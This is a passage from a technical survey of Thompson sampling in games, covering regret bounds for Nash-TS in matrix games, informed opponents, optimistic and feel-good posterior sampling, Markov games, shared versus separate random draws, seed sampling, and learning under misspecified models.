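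In the equilibrium of this matrix, player 1 shows heads with probability 0.475 and player 2 with probability 0.425. In the true game, player 1 could then earn 0.15 by always showing tails, and player 2 could earn 0.05 by always showing heads, so the gap is 0.20.

Abe and colleagues proved that in every fixed game with a unique Nash equilibrium, the expected cumulative gap is at most

C₁√T + C₂ log(eT) + C₃

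where the constants depend on the game and the noise. If the equilibrium is pure, C₁ is zero and the gap grows only as log T. If both players use all their actions in equilibrium, C₂ is zero.

The difference comes from how sensitive the equilibrium is to small errors. In matching pennies, any error in the sampled payoffs shifts the equilibrium probabilities slightly away from one half. When a game has a unique pure equilibrium, the sampled matrix has the same equilibrium as the true one once the errors are small enough, and the gap is then zero.

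### The exact size of the gap

Abe and colleagues also found the exact coefficient of √T for a mixed equilibrium. Matching pennies with σ = 1 shows where this coefficient comes from. After s rounds, the learner has observed each of the four cells about s/4 times, so each average has a variance of about 4/s. The random draw adds another 4/s, so each sampled payoff has a total variance of about 8/s.

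These errors make each player's probability of heads deviate from one half with a standard deviation of about 0.71/√s. A deviation of δ lets the other player gain 2|δ|, so the two deviations together create an expected gap of about 2.26/√s. Adding this up over T rounds gives

2 × 2.26 × √T ≈ 4.51√T

After 10,000 rounds, the total gap is therefore about 451. By then the gap in a single round is about 0.023, and a typical deviation from one half is 0.007. The strategies that the learner actually plays converge to the equilibrium. Unlike the samplers that best-responded to beliefs about each other, a Nash-TS learner plays a mixed strategy, and a small change in the sampled payoffs changes that strategy only slightly.

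When both players mix d actions equally in equilibrium, the coefficient is 4σ√(2d) Eₐ, where Eₐ is the expected maximum of d independent standard normal variables. Eₐ is 0.564 for two actions and 0.846 for three. The coefficient for rock-paper-scissors is therefore 8.29, and the total gap after 10,000 rounds is about 829. The coefficient doesn't depend on actions that neither player uses in equilibrium, or on the size of the stakes if the noise stays the same. If the players bet ten times as much on each coin, their probabilities deviate a tenth as far from one half, but a deviation of a given size adds ten times as much to the gap.

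### Learning without forced exploration

The main difficulty in the proof is that nothing forces the learner to explore after the first few rounds. In a bandit, an agent that overestimates an arm will pull it and correct the estimate, but in a game the learner may misjudge one cell and therefore play a strategy that rarely reaches it.

Abe and colleagues first consider rounds in which the sampled payoffs are far from the truth for the actions used in equilibrium. The learner's next draw has at least a fixed probability of being close to the truth in every cell that involves an equilibrium action, no matter how few observations the learner has made. Because the equilibrium is unique, such a draw leads the learner to play close to it, with a fair chance of observing each cell the equilibrium uses. The estimates of these cells therefore keep improving, and the expected number of rounds with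 badly inaccurate samples stays finite.

In most other rounds, the learner uses the right actions with slightly wrong probabilities. The gap is then roughly proportional to the errors in the sampled payoffs, which shrink as 1/√N, and these gaps add up to the √T term.

In the remaining rounds, an action outside the equilibrium wrongly appears profitable. Ruling out such an action takes on the order of log T observations, but the learner may not make one in every such round. The proof compares the draws in these rounds with similar draws in which only one outside action looks slightly profitable. After a draw of the second kind, the learner must play that action with substantial probability, together with the other player's equilibrium actions, so it has a good chance of observing the relevant cell. This limits the expected number of mistaken rounds to the order of log T.

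### How much better any method could do

Abe and colleagues proved that no method can improve on √T for all games with mixed equilibria. For every method, every T and every number of actions m from four upwards, there is an m × m game with payoffs between −R and R in which the expected cumulative gap is at least

(1/8192) × min{RT/m, σ√(mT log m)}

With four actions, R = σ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is only about 0.03. It therefore establishes the rate of growth but is far too small to show how close the constant for Nash-TS is to the best possible.

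For pure equilibria they proved a more informative bound in games where the payoff is the sum of one number for player 1's action and another for player 2's. A method must keep trying an inferior action to be sure it is not the best, and it needs more trials when the difference is small. If each player has one inferior action, which is worse by g₁ per round for player 1 and by g₂ for player 2, the cumulative gap must eventually grow at least as fast as 2σ²(1/g₁ + 1/g₂) log T. This bound applies to every method that performs well across the whole family of games. A method that assumed the right answer for one game could do better there but would fail in others.

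### Simulations of Nash-TS

Abe and colleagues tested Nash-TS in six games, running 100 trials of 100,000 rounds in each, with σ = 0.2. Three were small games with a unique equilibrium, one had several, and two were random games with 25 and 50 actions per player. They compared Nash-TS with UCB applied to both players and with PMO-LB, a 2026 method that recomputes its strategies at doubling intervals.

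Nash-TS had the lowest average cumulative gap in all six games. Its advantage over PMO-LB was large when the equilibrium left some actions unused, but the two performed similarly when both players used every action. In the two small games with mixed equilibria, the gap divided by √t approached the predicted coefficient. The comparison with PMO-LB is fairly strong because PMO-LB was tuned separately for each game, whereas UCB was not tuned.

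A further test used a greedy learner, which skipped the random draw and played an equilibrium of the average observed payoffs. Its results varied much more than those of Nash-TS, apparently because it sometimes kept relying on poor early estimates. Sampling from the posterior therefore seems to provide the exploration that Nash-TS needs to correct such estimates. Nash-TS also did well in the game with several equilibria, a case the theorem does not cover.

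### Why the informed opponent does not contradict this

The game with the unknown r satisfies the conditions of the theorem on Nash-TS. When r is 1, it has a unique pure equilibrium, so the cumulative gap grows only as log T. Its payoffs also have the additive form that the second lower bound requires, with g₁ = g₂ = 1. If σ is 1, the cumulative gap of a generally good method cannot grow more slowly than 4 log T, which is about 37 at 10,000 rounds. A Thompson sampling agent lost 2,500 in the same game against the informed opponent.

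The difference is in who controls the observations. A Nash-TS learner observes top against left at the start, and it can return to that cell because it chooses for both players. Even without the initial observation, it would soon discover r if there were no noise. Whenever it drew r = −1, both players would mix equally and reach the unknown cell with probability 1/4, so they would reach it in one round out of eight on average. The informed opponent never lets play reach that cell.

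The theorem therefore shows that Thompson sampling can be a good way to compute the equilibrium of an unknown game, for example in a simulator, but not that a player can safely use the method against an opponent who knows more.

### When each player draws separately

Two independent players who use Thompson sampling would each draw their own matrix. Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, analysed this case for players who share the same prior and see the same history. Their result covers games with changing states, as does a similar bound by Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*. For a single m × n matrix with payoffs between −1 and 1, player 1's expected regret against the value lies between plus and minus

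37√(mnT log(mnT))

In a 2 × 2 game with 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 24,100. This is more than the largest possible regret of 20,000, so the bound is informative only over more rounds.

Yueh and colleagues also proved that a single Thompson sampling player has the same upper bound on its regret against any opponent whose strategy depends only on the shared history. Given that history, the true game and the sampled game have the same probability distribution, and therefore the same expected value. The player's strategy guarantees the value of the sampled game against any opponent, so its expected regret is at most the average difference between the sampled and true payoffs in the cells the players visit. This difference shrinks as they visit those cells.

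This argument fails if the opponent's strategy depends on the true game in some other way. The table shows the learner's regret per round in the game with unknown r, against an opponent who always plays right without knowing r and against one who knows r and plays its equilibrium strategy.

| True value of r | Uninformed opponent, always right | Informed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
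| −1 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1/8 |

An opponent who does not know r gains by always playing right if r is 1, but loses just as much if r is −1. An opponent who knows r always plays right when r is 1 and mixes equally when r is −1, so losses in the second case do not cancel its gains in the first.

The bounds of Yueh and colleagues do not limit the duality gap, because positive and negative regrets can cancel. Separate draws may still work about as well as a shared one in simple games. One term of the gap depends only on x and the other only on y, so for a given posterior, the gap's expected value in the next round is the same whether or not the players share a draw. Sharing can make a difference only by changing which cells they observe. In matching pennies, separate samplers that approach the equilibrium would also observe each cell about a quarter of the time, which suggests the same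 total gap of about 451 after 10,000 rounds. The Nash-TS theorem does not prove this, because it assumes a shared draw.

In the game with the unknown r, separate draws would even reveal r sooner. The opponent would play left with probability 1/4 and the learner would play top with probability 3/4, so the two would reach the unknown cell in 3 of 16 rounds, compared with 2 of 16 with a shared draw.

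Separate sampling also performs well in the available simulations when neither player has an advantage. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that Thompson sampling performed well against itself in rock-paper-scissors with unknown payoffs, but badly against a best responder. In a pursuit game on a small grid, Yueh and colleagues found that regret stayed near zero when both players sampled and was highest against an opponent who knew the true game.

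### Drawing several samples and keeping the best

Thompson sampling can be made more reliable against an opponent by making its draws more optimistic. Li and colleagues do this for players who want low regret against their best fixed action, rather than against the value of the game. The two benchmarks differ when the opponent is weak. If the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays scissors 60% of the time and the other actions 20% each, always playing rock earns 0.4 per round on average. An equilibrium strategy earns 0 on average, so its regret per round is 0 against the value of the game and 0.4 against the best fixed action.

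After each round, their agent sees the opponent's action, samples what each of its own actions would have earned against it, and passes these sampled rewards to a standard no-regret rule, without computing an equilibrium. One such rule is regret matching, which chooses each action with probability proportional to how much more it would have earned in total than the agent's actual play.

With ordinary Thompson sampling, this combination can fail in the following game:

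| | Opponent: left | Opponent: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: top** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Agent: bottom** | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the agent starts with bottom while the opponent plays left. The agent soon learns that this pays 0.5, but it has never tried top against left. If its posterior for that payoff is still normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the imagined rewards for top average −0.08 after the algorithm caps them at 1. Some draws are high, but regret matching sums them all, so top falls behind by an average of about 0.58 per round. Li and colleagues proved that if the opponent keeps playing left, the probability that the agent never leaves bottom stays above a positive constant. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to time. An agent that acted directly on each new draw would sometimes try top, but regret matching sums the draws, which removes the randomness that would have made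 the agent explore.

Optimistic Thompson sampling draws several values for each payoff, keeps the largest and limits it to the range from 0 to 1. With ten draws, the average imagined reward for top in the example rises from −0.08 to 0.95. This is above the 0.5 from bottom, so the agent soon tries top and learns its true payoff. The general proof requires enough draws that the chance of underestimating a payoff is at most of order 1/√T.

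Li and colleagues proved that the regret is then at most the regret of the no-regret rule with full information, plus a term for the extra regret from having to learn the payoffs. With Hedge, which weights actions exponentially as smooth fictitious play does, the first term is of order √(T log k) for k actions. The second depends on how much the player can learn about the payoffs from its observations. If similar actions have similar payoffs, this term can grow only logarithmically with k.

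In random games with 50 actions per player, the optimistic samplers learned faster than UCB and much faster than Exp3, including against best-responding opponents. Li and colleagues also simulated a radar trying to avoid a jammer. Optimistic sampling with Hedge needed 3.7% as many observations as Exp3 to reach an average regret of 0.01. Exp3 does not use the opponent's actions, so part of this advantage comes from the extra information rather than from sampling.

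### Forced exploration and several equilibria

The theorem on Nash-TS requires a unique equilibrium partly because, when there is only one, an accurate draw leads the learner to observe all the cells that the equilibrium uses. With several equilibria, the learner might settle on one and neglect cells that it needs to check. *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (Xiang, Wang and Cai, 2026) avoids this problem by forcing both players to explore.

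The OnGameLearn algorithm estimates the equilibrium by adding a small bonus for mixed strategies, so that the estimated game has exactly one solution. The bonus shrinks over time. The algorithm can choose actions by Thompson sampling, UCB or ε-greedy exploration. In each case, it gives every pair of actions a probability of at least εₜ²/(mn) in round t, where εₜ also shrinks over time. The estimated strategies then approach the set of equilibria, even if the game has several.

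More exploration improves the estimates but moves play away from equilibrium. The error in the estimated payoffs after t rounds is of order 1/(εₜ√t), and the loss from exploring is of order εₜ. These balance when εₜ is about t^(−1/4), which gives a cumulative duality gap of order √(mn) T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. At 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, compared with 100 for √T. The guarantee is weaker because it also covers games with several equilibria. These rates do not show which method would perform better in a particular game.

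Xiang and colleagues also allow the payoffs to depend on information that both players see before each round. In their example, two hotels set prices after seeing how far ahead a customer is booking, the length of the stay and the number of guests. The same T^(3/4) rate holds if the payoffs are linear in this information. They report simulations of the versions with UCB and ε-greedy exploration, but not of the version with Thompson sampling.

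Forced exploration by the learner alone would not help against the informed opponent. In the game with the unknown r, the learner already plays top three quarters of the time but never learns r, because the opponent never plays left.

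## Games with changing states, and whether agents share their random draw

In a matrix game, the players face the same payoffs in every round. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, adds a state, such as the positions of two vehicles, and the players' actions affect both the current payoffs and the next state. A Thompson sampling agent that does not know how the state changes can draw one set of transition rules from its posterior, compute an equilibrium strategy for the game with those rules, and follow it for several rounds before drawing again.

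Suppose two players play matching pennies twice. If both show heads in the first round, the game moves with unknown probability p to a state where player 2 pays player 1 two points. Otherwise they play a normal second round, which is worth 0. A sampler draws a value for p and works backwards from the second round. It adds the expected value of the next state to the first-round payoffs, which raises player 1's payoff for two heads from 1 to 1 + 2p. In equilibrium, each player shows heads in the first round with probability 2/(4 + 2p), which is 1/2 if the sampled p is 0 and 1/3 if it is 1.

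Following one sample for several rounds also lets an agent complete long plans, such as the run of ten identical actions in Ortega and Braun's example.

### Several players learning the same drift

In the continuous-time game of Cohen and colleagues, each player i controls its own position Xᵢ, which changes according to

dXᵢ = (A Xᵢ − αᵢ) dt + σᵢ dWᵢ

Here αᵢ is the player's action and Wᵢ is random noise. The drift A is the same for all players and is the only thing they do not know. It is a number if positions have one dimension and a matrix if they have more. If it is negative, it pulls positions towards zero. Each player has a normal prior for A, restricted to a certain range, and sees only its own path.

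The players affect each other only through their costs. Each player's cost rises with its effort and its distance from its preferred position, and also depends on the other players' positions. Cohen and colleagues suggest as an example electricity consumers who try to keep their long-run costs low while learning how quickly prices return to normal.

Suppose there are two players, and player i's cost per unit of time is (Xᵢ − 1)² + (Xᵢ − 1)Xⱼ + Xⱼ² + αᵢ²/2. If both know A, the equilibrium action at position x is

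α = A x + k(x − η), with k = √(A² + 2)

The first term cancels the drift, and the second moves the player towards a target η. The target also depends on A, because staying in place against the drift takes effort. If A is −0.5, the target is 0.62. A player that samples A = 0 aims for 0.67 instead, but the drift it ignores keeps its average position at about 0.49. The gap between this position and the player's target is evidence against the sampled value.

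Each player keeps a sampled A for at least one unit of time. After that, it draws again as soon as one of two things happens:

- its posterior variance has halved since the last draw (with several dimensions, the determinant of the covariance matrix);
- the current episode, the time since the last draw, is one unit longer than the previous episode.

Draws therefore become less frequent. If only the second condition ever applied, the episodes would last 2, 3, 4 and so on, and about 140 draws would cover the first 10,000 units of time.

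### Regret and equilibrium with an unknown drift

Cohen and colleagues define a player's regret as how much its cost exceeds its equilibrium cost when A is known. They calculate the player's cost as if the other players' positions already followed their equilibrium distribution, so this regret leaves out the effect of the others' early mistakes. They prove that this regret is at most of order √(T log T) after time T, for any number of players.

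The proof splits the regret into three parts. The first is the difference between the equilibrium costs for the sampled and the true A. Given the player's data, and before it looks at its draw, the two have the same distribution, so this part grows only with the number of draws, which is of order √(T log T). The second part depends only on the first and last positions and stays bounded. The third comes from wrong predictions about how the position will move. The total squared error of the sampled A grows only as log T, so this part is also of order at most √(T log T). With d dimensions and noise of size ‖σ‖, the theorem's coefficient is the smaller of d and ‖σ‖³√d, but the terms in the proof add up to the larger.

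No player's data depend on what the others do, so the number of players does not matter, and the main difficulty of learning in games, that other players change as they learn, does not arise. The proof also rules out traps by assuming that a strategy computed for any A in the prior's range keeps the position stable under any other A in that range. Without this assumption, a bad draw could drive a player away from its resting point. In the example above, if the true A were 1 and a player sampled −2, its distance from that point would triple every two units of time.

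Cohen and colleagues also proved that it is a Nash equilibrium for every player to use their algorithm. They compare each player's path with the one the player would have taken knowing A, with the same starting point and the same noise. The average squared distance between the two paths goes to zero, so the long-run average cost is the same for both. Long-run average cost ignores any loss whose average goes to zero over time, so the theorem does not show that sampling is the best way to learn A. The players cannot see each other, so the theorem also does not cover strategies such as tit-for-tat, which respond to what another player did.

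Cohen and colleagues ran simulations with ten players and two-dimensional positions up to T = 10,000 and compared four quantities with their theoretical bounds. The third column gives the bounds without their constants.

| Total over time T | Bound grows as | At T = 10,000 | Growth in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the sampled A | log T | 9 | consistent with the bound |
| Regret | √(T log T) | 303 | about as fast as the bound |
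| Squared distance from the path with A known | √(T log T) | 303 | slower than the bound |
| Squared difference from the actions with A known | T^(3/4) √(log T) | 3,035 | slower than the bound |

A player that used its posterior mean instead of a random draw had slightly lower regret at the very start but higher regret later. Changing the prior's mean, variance or shape had little effect on long-run regret. Regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions across tests with 2, 5, 10 and 20.

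### Zero-sum Markov games

When the players share a state, an opponent can influence which parts of the game the agent observes. Results for zero-sum Markov games differ in their assumptions about the opponent and their benchmark for regret.

In *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Xiong, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), the algorithm controls both players. *Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL* (Qiu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) covers games where the algorithm controls the opponent and games where it does not, and allows part of the state to be hidden.

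| Result | Opponent | Benchmark for regret |
|---|---|---|
| Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues | Uncontrolled; knows only the shared history | The highest long-run average reward the agent could guarantee if it knew the rules |
| Yueh and colleagues | Another sampler, or any opponent that knows only the shared history | The value of the true game |
| Xiong and colleagues | Controlled; helps the main player learn | The value of the game, compared with what the main player's strategy guarantees |
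| Qiu and colleagues, self-play | Controlled; both players learn | Zero duality gap |
| Qiu and colleagues, adversarial | Uncontrolled; may use any strategy | The value of the game, compared with the reward earned |

In the game studied by Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, play never restarts, and the agent knows the rewards but not the rules by which the state changes. The agent draws new rules when visits to some combination of state and actions have doubled or the current episode is longer than the previous one. The regret bound requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, whatever fixed strategy the opponent uses. Otherwise the opponent might trap the agent in a bad state before the agent had learned to avoid it, and regret would grow in proportion to time.

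Yueh and colleagues study agents that play episodes of fixed length and draw once at the start of each. In their pursuit game, two players move on a three-by-three grid for ten steps, and each moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75. The Thompson sampling agent had its lowest regret against an opponent that used fictitious play with an estimated model. The experiment was too short for the theoretical regret bound to be useful, because with 81 possible states and four actions per player, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the players have completed more than ten billion episodes.

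Xiong et al. and Qiu et al. use feel-good Thompson sampling, which changes the distribution from which the agent draws. They multiply each hypothesis's weight by e^(γV), where V is the value of the game under that hypothesis and γ is a positive number, so the agent more often draws hypotheses under which the game is good for it.

O'Donoghue and colleagues' game with the unknown payoff r shows why this helps. Against an informed opponent, a plain sampler lost 2,500 points on average in 10,000 rounds because it kept drawing r = −1. The game's value is 1/2 lower under that hypothesis, so setting γ = 10 reduces the probability of drawing it from 1/2 to 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%. The expected loss falls to about 33. Qiu and colleagues increase γ in proportion to √T. Their regret bound against an uncontrolled opponent holds for each fixed game, so unlike the bounds for plain sampling, it covers opponents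 who know the true game.

When Qiu and colleagues control both sides, the main player draws an optimistic hypothesis about the rules of the game and plays an equilibrium strategy for it. The helper makes a separate draw that favours hypotheses in which the main player's strategy does badly, and plays a best response to that strategy. This exposes weaknesses that the main player can correct. Xiong and colleagues use a similar helper but sample the values of actions instead of the rules of the game. They acknowledge that this sampling may take too much computation to be practical.

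Forcing an agent to explore is another way to make sure it learns all the rules. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions in Markov Decision Process* (Li and Laber, 2019) does this by making a Thompson sampling agent occasionally choose a random action, and extends its results on posteriors to Markov games.

### When agents should share a draw

In some games, players need to act on the same hypothesis. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and two payoff tables are equally likely. Both players earn 1 if they both choose left under the first table, or both choose right under the second. Otherwise, they earn 0. Each player samples a table and plays the best action for that table, and both see the actions and payoffs.

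| | Separate draws | Common draw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mismatch in the first round | 1/2 | 0 |
| Chance that both earn 1 in the first round | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the first round reveals the true table | 1/2 | 1 |
| Expected total loss per player | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A mismatch pays 0 under both tables, so the players learn nothing from it. The problem gets much worse with more players. If ten players all had to make the same choice, separate draws would match only once in 512 rounds on average.

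The players can share a draw without communicating during the game if they start with the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each plays left if the next number is below the probability it assigns to the first table. If they have seen different data and their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, they choose different actions only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens 10% of the time. With separate draws, they would choose different actions half the time.

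Cooperating agents do not need a separate payoff for every joint action (each combination of their actions) if each agent's choice affects only a few others. Twenty agents with two actions each have more than a million joint actions. If they stand in a line and the total reward is the sum of one payoff for each pair of neighbours, a hypothesis needs only 19 × 4 = 76 numbers. The agents can find the best joint action for a sampled hypothesis by working along the line and recording each agent's best action for each action the next agent might take. They still need to share one draw, because otherwise neighbours would be optimising for different hypotheses.

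Sharing a draw matters less when small differences in beliefs cause only small differences in behaviour. Cohen and colleagues' results hold whether the players' draws are independent or related. In their game, each player's action changes gradually with its sampled A, whereas in the game with two tables a different draw reverses the player's choice.

Sharing a random draw with an opponent can be a disadvantage, because the opponent can use it to work out the player's mixed strategy and exploit any error in it. The algorithm of Abe and colleagues avoids this problem because one learner chooses for both sides.

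### When agents should explore separately

Agents that learn about the same environment without affecting each other's rewards often do better if they try different things. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) study agents that share all their data as they go but start and act at different times. They argue that such agents need to respond to new data, keep to a plan long enough to learn from it, and divide the exploration among themselves.

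| Method | Responds to new data | Keeps to a plan | Divides the exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw per agent for the whole episode | no | yes | yes |
| A new draw before every action | yes | no | yes |
| Optimism without randomness | yes | yes | not always |
| Seed sampling | yes | yes | yes |

In seed sampling, their proposed method, each agent draws a random seed once and keeps it. A fixed formula combines the seed with the current posterior to give the agent's hypothesis. For a single unknown payoff with a normal posterior, the hypothesis is

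posterior mean + seed × posterior standard deviation

where the seed comes from a standard normal distribution. Suppose an agent's seed is 1.5 and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so the agent first assumes a payoff of 15. If other agents' data change the mean to 4 and the standard deviation to 1, it now assumes 5.5. It remains optimistic about this payoff, but its hypothesis changes only when the data do.

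In one example, agents start in the middle of a chain of 100 points and have 150 steps. One end of the chain gives a large reward and the other an equally large penalty, but the agents do not know which is which. An agent that draws a new sample before every step moves back and forth at random. If each step is treated as a coin toss, the agent's chance of reaching either end is about one in 10,000. With seed sampling, about half the agents head for each end, and when the first one arrives, the others learn which end has the reward and can turn round if necessary.

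A second example shows that agents do worse when they all explore the same thing. Each agent commits to one of ten paths, and the payoff at the end of each path is unknown, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 10. An optimistic rule without randomness first sends every agent down the path with the most uncertain payoff. This rule needed 100,000 agents to reach the average regret that seed sampling reached with 100. Drawing again before every action worked as well as seed sampling here, because agents could not change paths once they had started.

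Thompson sampling with a common draw would have the same weakness, though Dimakopoulou and Van Roy did not test it. Ten agents that started together with a common draw would explore only one path, whereas with separate draws they would explore about 6.5 different paths on average. Exploring more paths helps the next agent choose better. It can expect to earn about 4 if it knows the payoff of only one path, and about 16 if it knows all ten.

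In a more complex test, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step route through a random network. Total regret was 49.9% higher with the optimistic rule than with seed sampling, and 191% higher than with seed sampling when agents made a new random draw before every action. Keeping to a plan therefore mattered more here than dividing the exploration.

Later work applied the idea to harder problems. In *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. With enough agents running in parallel, seed sampling achieved a high reward within 20 seconds of learning. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that seed sampling assumes all agents face identical environments, and studies agents whose environments differ.

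### Agreeing on an equilibrium

Even players who sample the same game may choose incompatible strategies if the game has several equilibria. Two drivers who must choose the same side of the road will choose different sides half the time if each picks one of the two equilibria at random. More data about the payoffs cannot solve this problem, because it remains even when both drivers know the payoffs exactly. They also need a common rule for choosing an equilibrium.

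Some rules work only if the players share a draw. Suppose both drivers get a payoff of 1 on the left and 0.9 on the right, and each picks the side with the higher payoff in its own sampled table. If their posteriors are centred on the true payoffs with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each payoff, each driver picks left with probability 0.76, and they choose different sides 36% of the time. If the two sides had equal payoffs, separate draws would lead to a mismatch half the time, however precise the posteriors became. With a shared draw, any fixed rule avoids the mismatch. A rule such as "choose left whenever both choosing left is an equilibrium" also works with separate draws, as long as both sampled tables have that equilibrium.

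In two-player zero-sum games, the players do not need to agree on an equilibrium. Xiong and colleagues note that such a game can have several equilibrium strategies but only one value. If the players take their strategies from different equilibria, player 1's strategy still guarantees it at least that value, and player 2's strategy still limits player 1 to at most that value. Neither can gain by changing strategy, so the two strategies also form an equilibrium. This applies only if both players are solving the same game, and the learning problem that led Abe and colleagues to assume a unique equilibrium remains.

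Cohen and colleagues study a game that is not zero-sum, but their assumptions imply that it has only one solution of the form the players use, so all players compute the same equilibrium for a given A. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can pick strategies from different equilibria. If one chooses tit-for-tat and the other chooses permanent defection, both defect from the second round on. Yueh and colleagues leave games that are not zero-sum to future work.

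## What happens when no hypothesis fits the other agent

If a player assumes that its opponent's strategy is fixed while the opponent is still learning, none of the player's hypotheses is true, so its model is misspecified. Ortega and Braun's convergence theorem does not apply to such a player. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes Thompson sampling with wrong hypotheses in the simplest case, with one agent, a fixed environment, two actions and two models. The paper does not study games, but the feedback it describes between an agent's actions and the evidence the agent sees also arises in games.

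### Evidence that depends on the agent's own actions

Suppose model v predicts a mean reward of 1 from action 1 and 0 from action 2, while model γ predicts the reverse. Rewards have normal noise with variance 1. The agent plays action 1 when it samples v and action 2 when it samples γ.

Let π be the weight of v. Dai and colleagues track the log-odds S = log [π/(1 − π)], because each observation simply adds a number to S. After action i, the average of that number is the drift

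Δᵢ = (vᵢ − γᵢ)(2gᵢ − vᵢ − γᵢ)/2

where gᵢ is the true mean reward and vᵢ and γᵢ are the two predictions. The drift is positive if v's prediction for that action is closer to the truth. In the example, Δ₁ = g₁ − 1/2 and Δ₂ = 1/2 − g₂. The agent plays action 1 with probability π, so S changes on average by πΔ₁ + (1 − π)Δ₂.

| True means | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Average change in S | Regime | Long-run beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
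| (1, 1) | +0.5 | −0.5 | π − 0.5 | Self-confirming | All weight on v or all on γ |
| (0.9, 0.2) | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0.3 + 0.1π | Uniform dominance | All weight on v |
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 − π | Self-defeating | Fluctuate forever |

When both actions pay 1, each model is right about the action it leads the agent to play. Ten rewards of exactly 1 from action 1 raise the weight of v from 0.5 to 0.993. The agent rejects γ because it is wrong about action 1, and so also discards γ's correct prediction about action 2. Dai and colleagues prove that S eventually leaves every bounded range permanently, so the agent settles on one model.

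Chance decides which model the agent ends with, and in this example the probability of ending with v equals v's prior weight. Whichever model the agent draws, the reward follows the distribution that model predicts, so the evidence is distributed as the agent's beliefs imply, and π does not change on average. If π starts at 0.7 and must end at 0 or 1, it ends at 1 with probability 0.7. An appendix to the paper gives this probability as −Δ₂/(Δ₁ − Δ₂), which would be 0.5 for every prior, but that formula gives the value of π at which the average change in S is zero.

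When both actions pay 0, playing action 1 produces evidence against v and playing action 2 produces evidence against γ, so S tends to return to the middle when it moves far away. Dai and colleagues prove that π never settles, however much data the agent collects, but that its probability distribution approaches a fixed one covering the whole range from 0 to 1. If we treat the changes in S as small, π is about equally likely to be anywhere in that range.

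Sampling does not cause this instability. The signs of the drifts depend only on the models and the truth, so an agent that always played the action with the higher expected reward would also keep switching.

### What a wrong model costs

The agent loses nothing when both actions have the same mean reward, so the effect on regret appears only when the true means differ. With means (1, 0.6), the example is still self-confirming. An agent that settles on γ almost always plays action 2, which yields 0.4 less per round on average than action 1.

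With means (0.4, 0), it is self-defeating. S has no long-run trend, so its average change is zero. This requires the agent to play action 1 in Δ₂/(Δ₂ − Δ₁) = 5/6 of rounds. It loses 0.4 in each remaining round, for a total of about 667 over 10,000 rounds. Regret grows in proportion to time in both cases.

Uniform dominance can also lead to regret, because the model that fits better may still rank the worse action higher. Suppose v predicts (1, 0.8), γ predicts (0, 2) and the true means are (0.9, 1). Model v is closer for both actions, so the agent ends up playing action 1 and loses 0.1 per round. Dai and colleagues' summary of the two-action case lists zero regret under uniform dominance, which is correct only if the better-fitting model ranks the better action higher. Their formula for many models also covers the case where it doesn't.

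The results apply to a seller who is wrong about how strongly customers react to price. Suppose the seller believes that raising the price by one unit reduces sales by one, when it actually reduces them by two. The seller considers a high-demand model, in which the best price is 3, and a low-demand model, in which the best price is 2.

| Price | Sales predicted by high-demand model | Sales predicted by low-demand model | True average sales |
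|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |

Charging 3 makes the low-demand model look better, and charging 2 makes the high-demand model look better, so the seller keeps switching prices even though demand never changes. If the seller instead overestimated customers' sensitivity to price, it could settle on one price but could not keep switching like this.

### More than two models

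With M models, Dai and colleagues measure each other model's log-odds against one reference model, so the average change in the log-odds is a vector with M − 1 entries. Each model's preferred action has its own drift vector, and the average change is the average of these vectors, weighted by the agent's belief in each model.

If no set of weights makes this average zero, the agent's beliefs approach a point where at least one model has no weight. The same analysis then applies to the remaining models. If some set of positive weights makes the average zero, beliefs may keep fluctuating around those weights or move away from them. For example, suppose there are three actions and each model predicts a payoff of 1 for a different action and 0 for the others. If every action pays 0, no model's weight converges to zero and the agent's beliefs never settle.

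When an agent has many models, it should be rare for all of them to survive. If the drifts are drawn at random from a distribution symmetric around zero, a balancing set of weights exists with probability 2^(1−M), which is 1/2 for two models and 1/512 for ten. A smaller group of models may still survive and keep the agent switching between them. The paper's conditions do not cover every case, and Dai and colleagues leave open whether more complicated cycles occur.

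### Equilibria with wrong beliefs

Economists have two equilibrium concepts for players with wrong beliefs. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and nothing it observes in equilibrium contradicts them. The player can still be wrong about what would follow from actions it never takes. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987, and Fudenberg and Levine did so independently in 1993. For example, suppose a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma always defects because it believes its opponent always will. The opponent actually defects first and then copies the player's previous action. The player's predictions are correct in every round, but with a discount factor of 0.9, always cooperating would earn it a discounted total of 27 instead of 10.

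A Thompson sampling agent can escape this trap if it gives some weight to the hypothesis that the opponent copies its moves. Mutual defection is not evidence against that hypothesis, so the agent eventually samples it and tries cooperating. An agent in Dai and colleagues' self-confirming regime cannot escape this way, because the evidence from action 1 drives the weight of the alternative hypothesis to zero.

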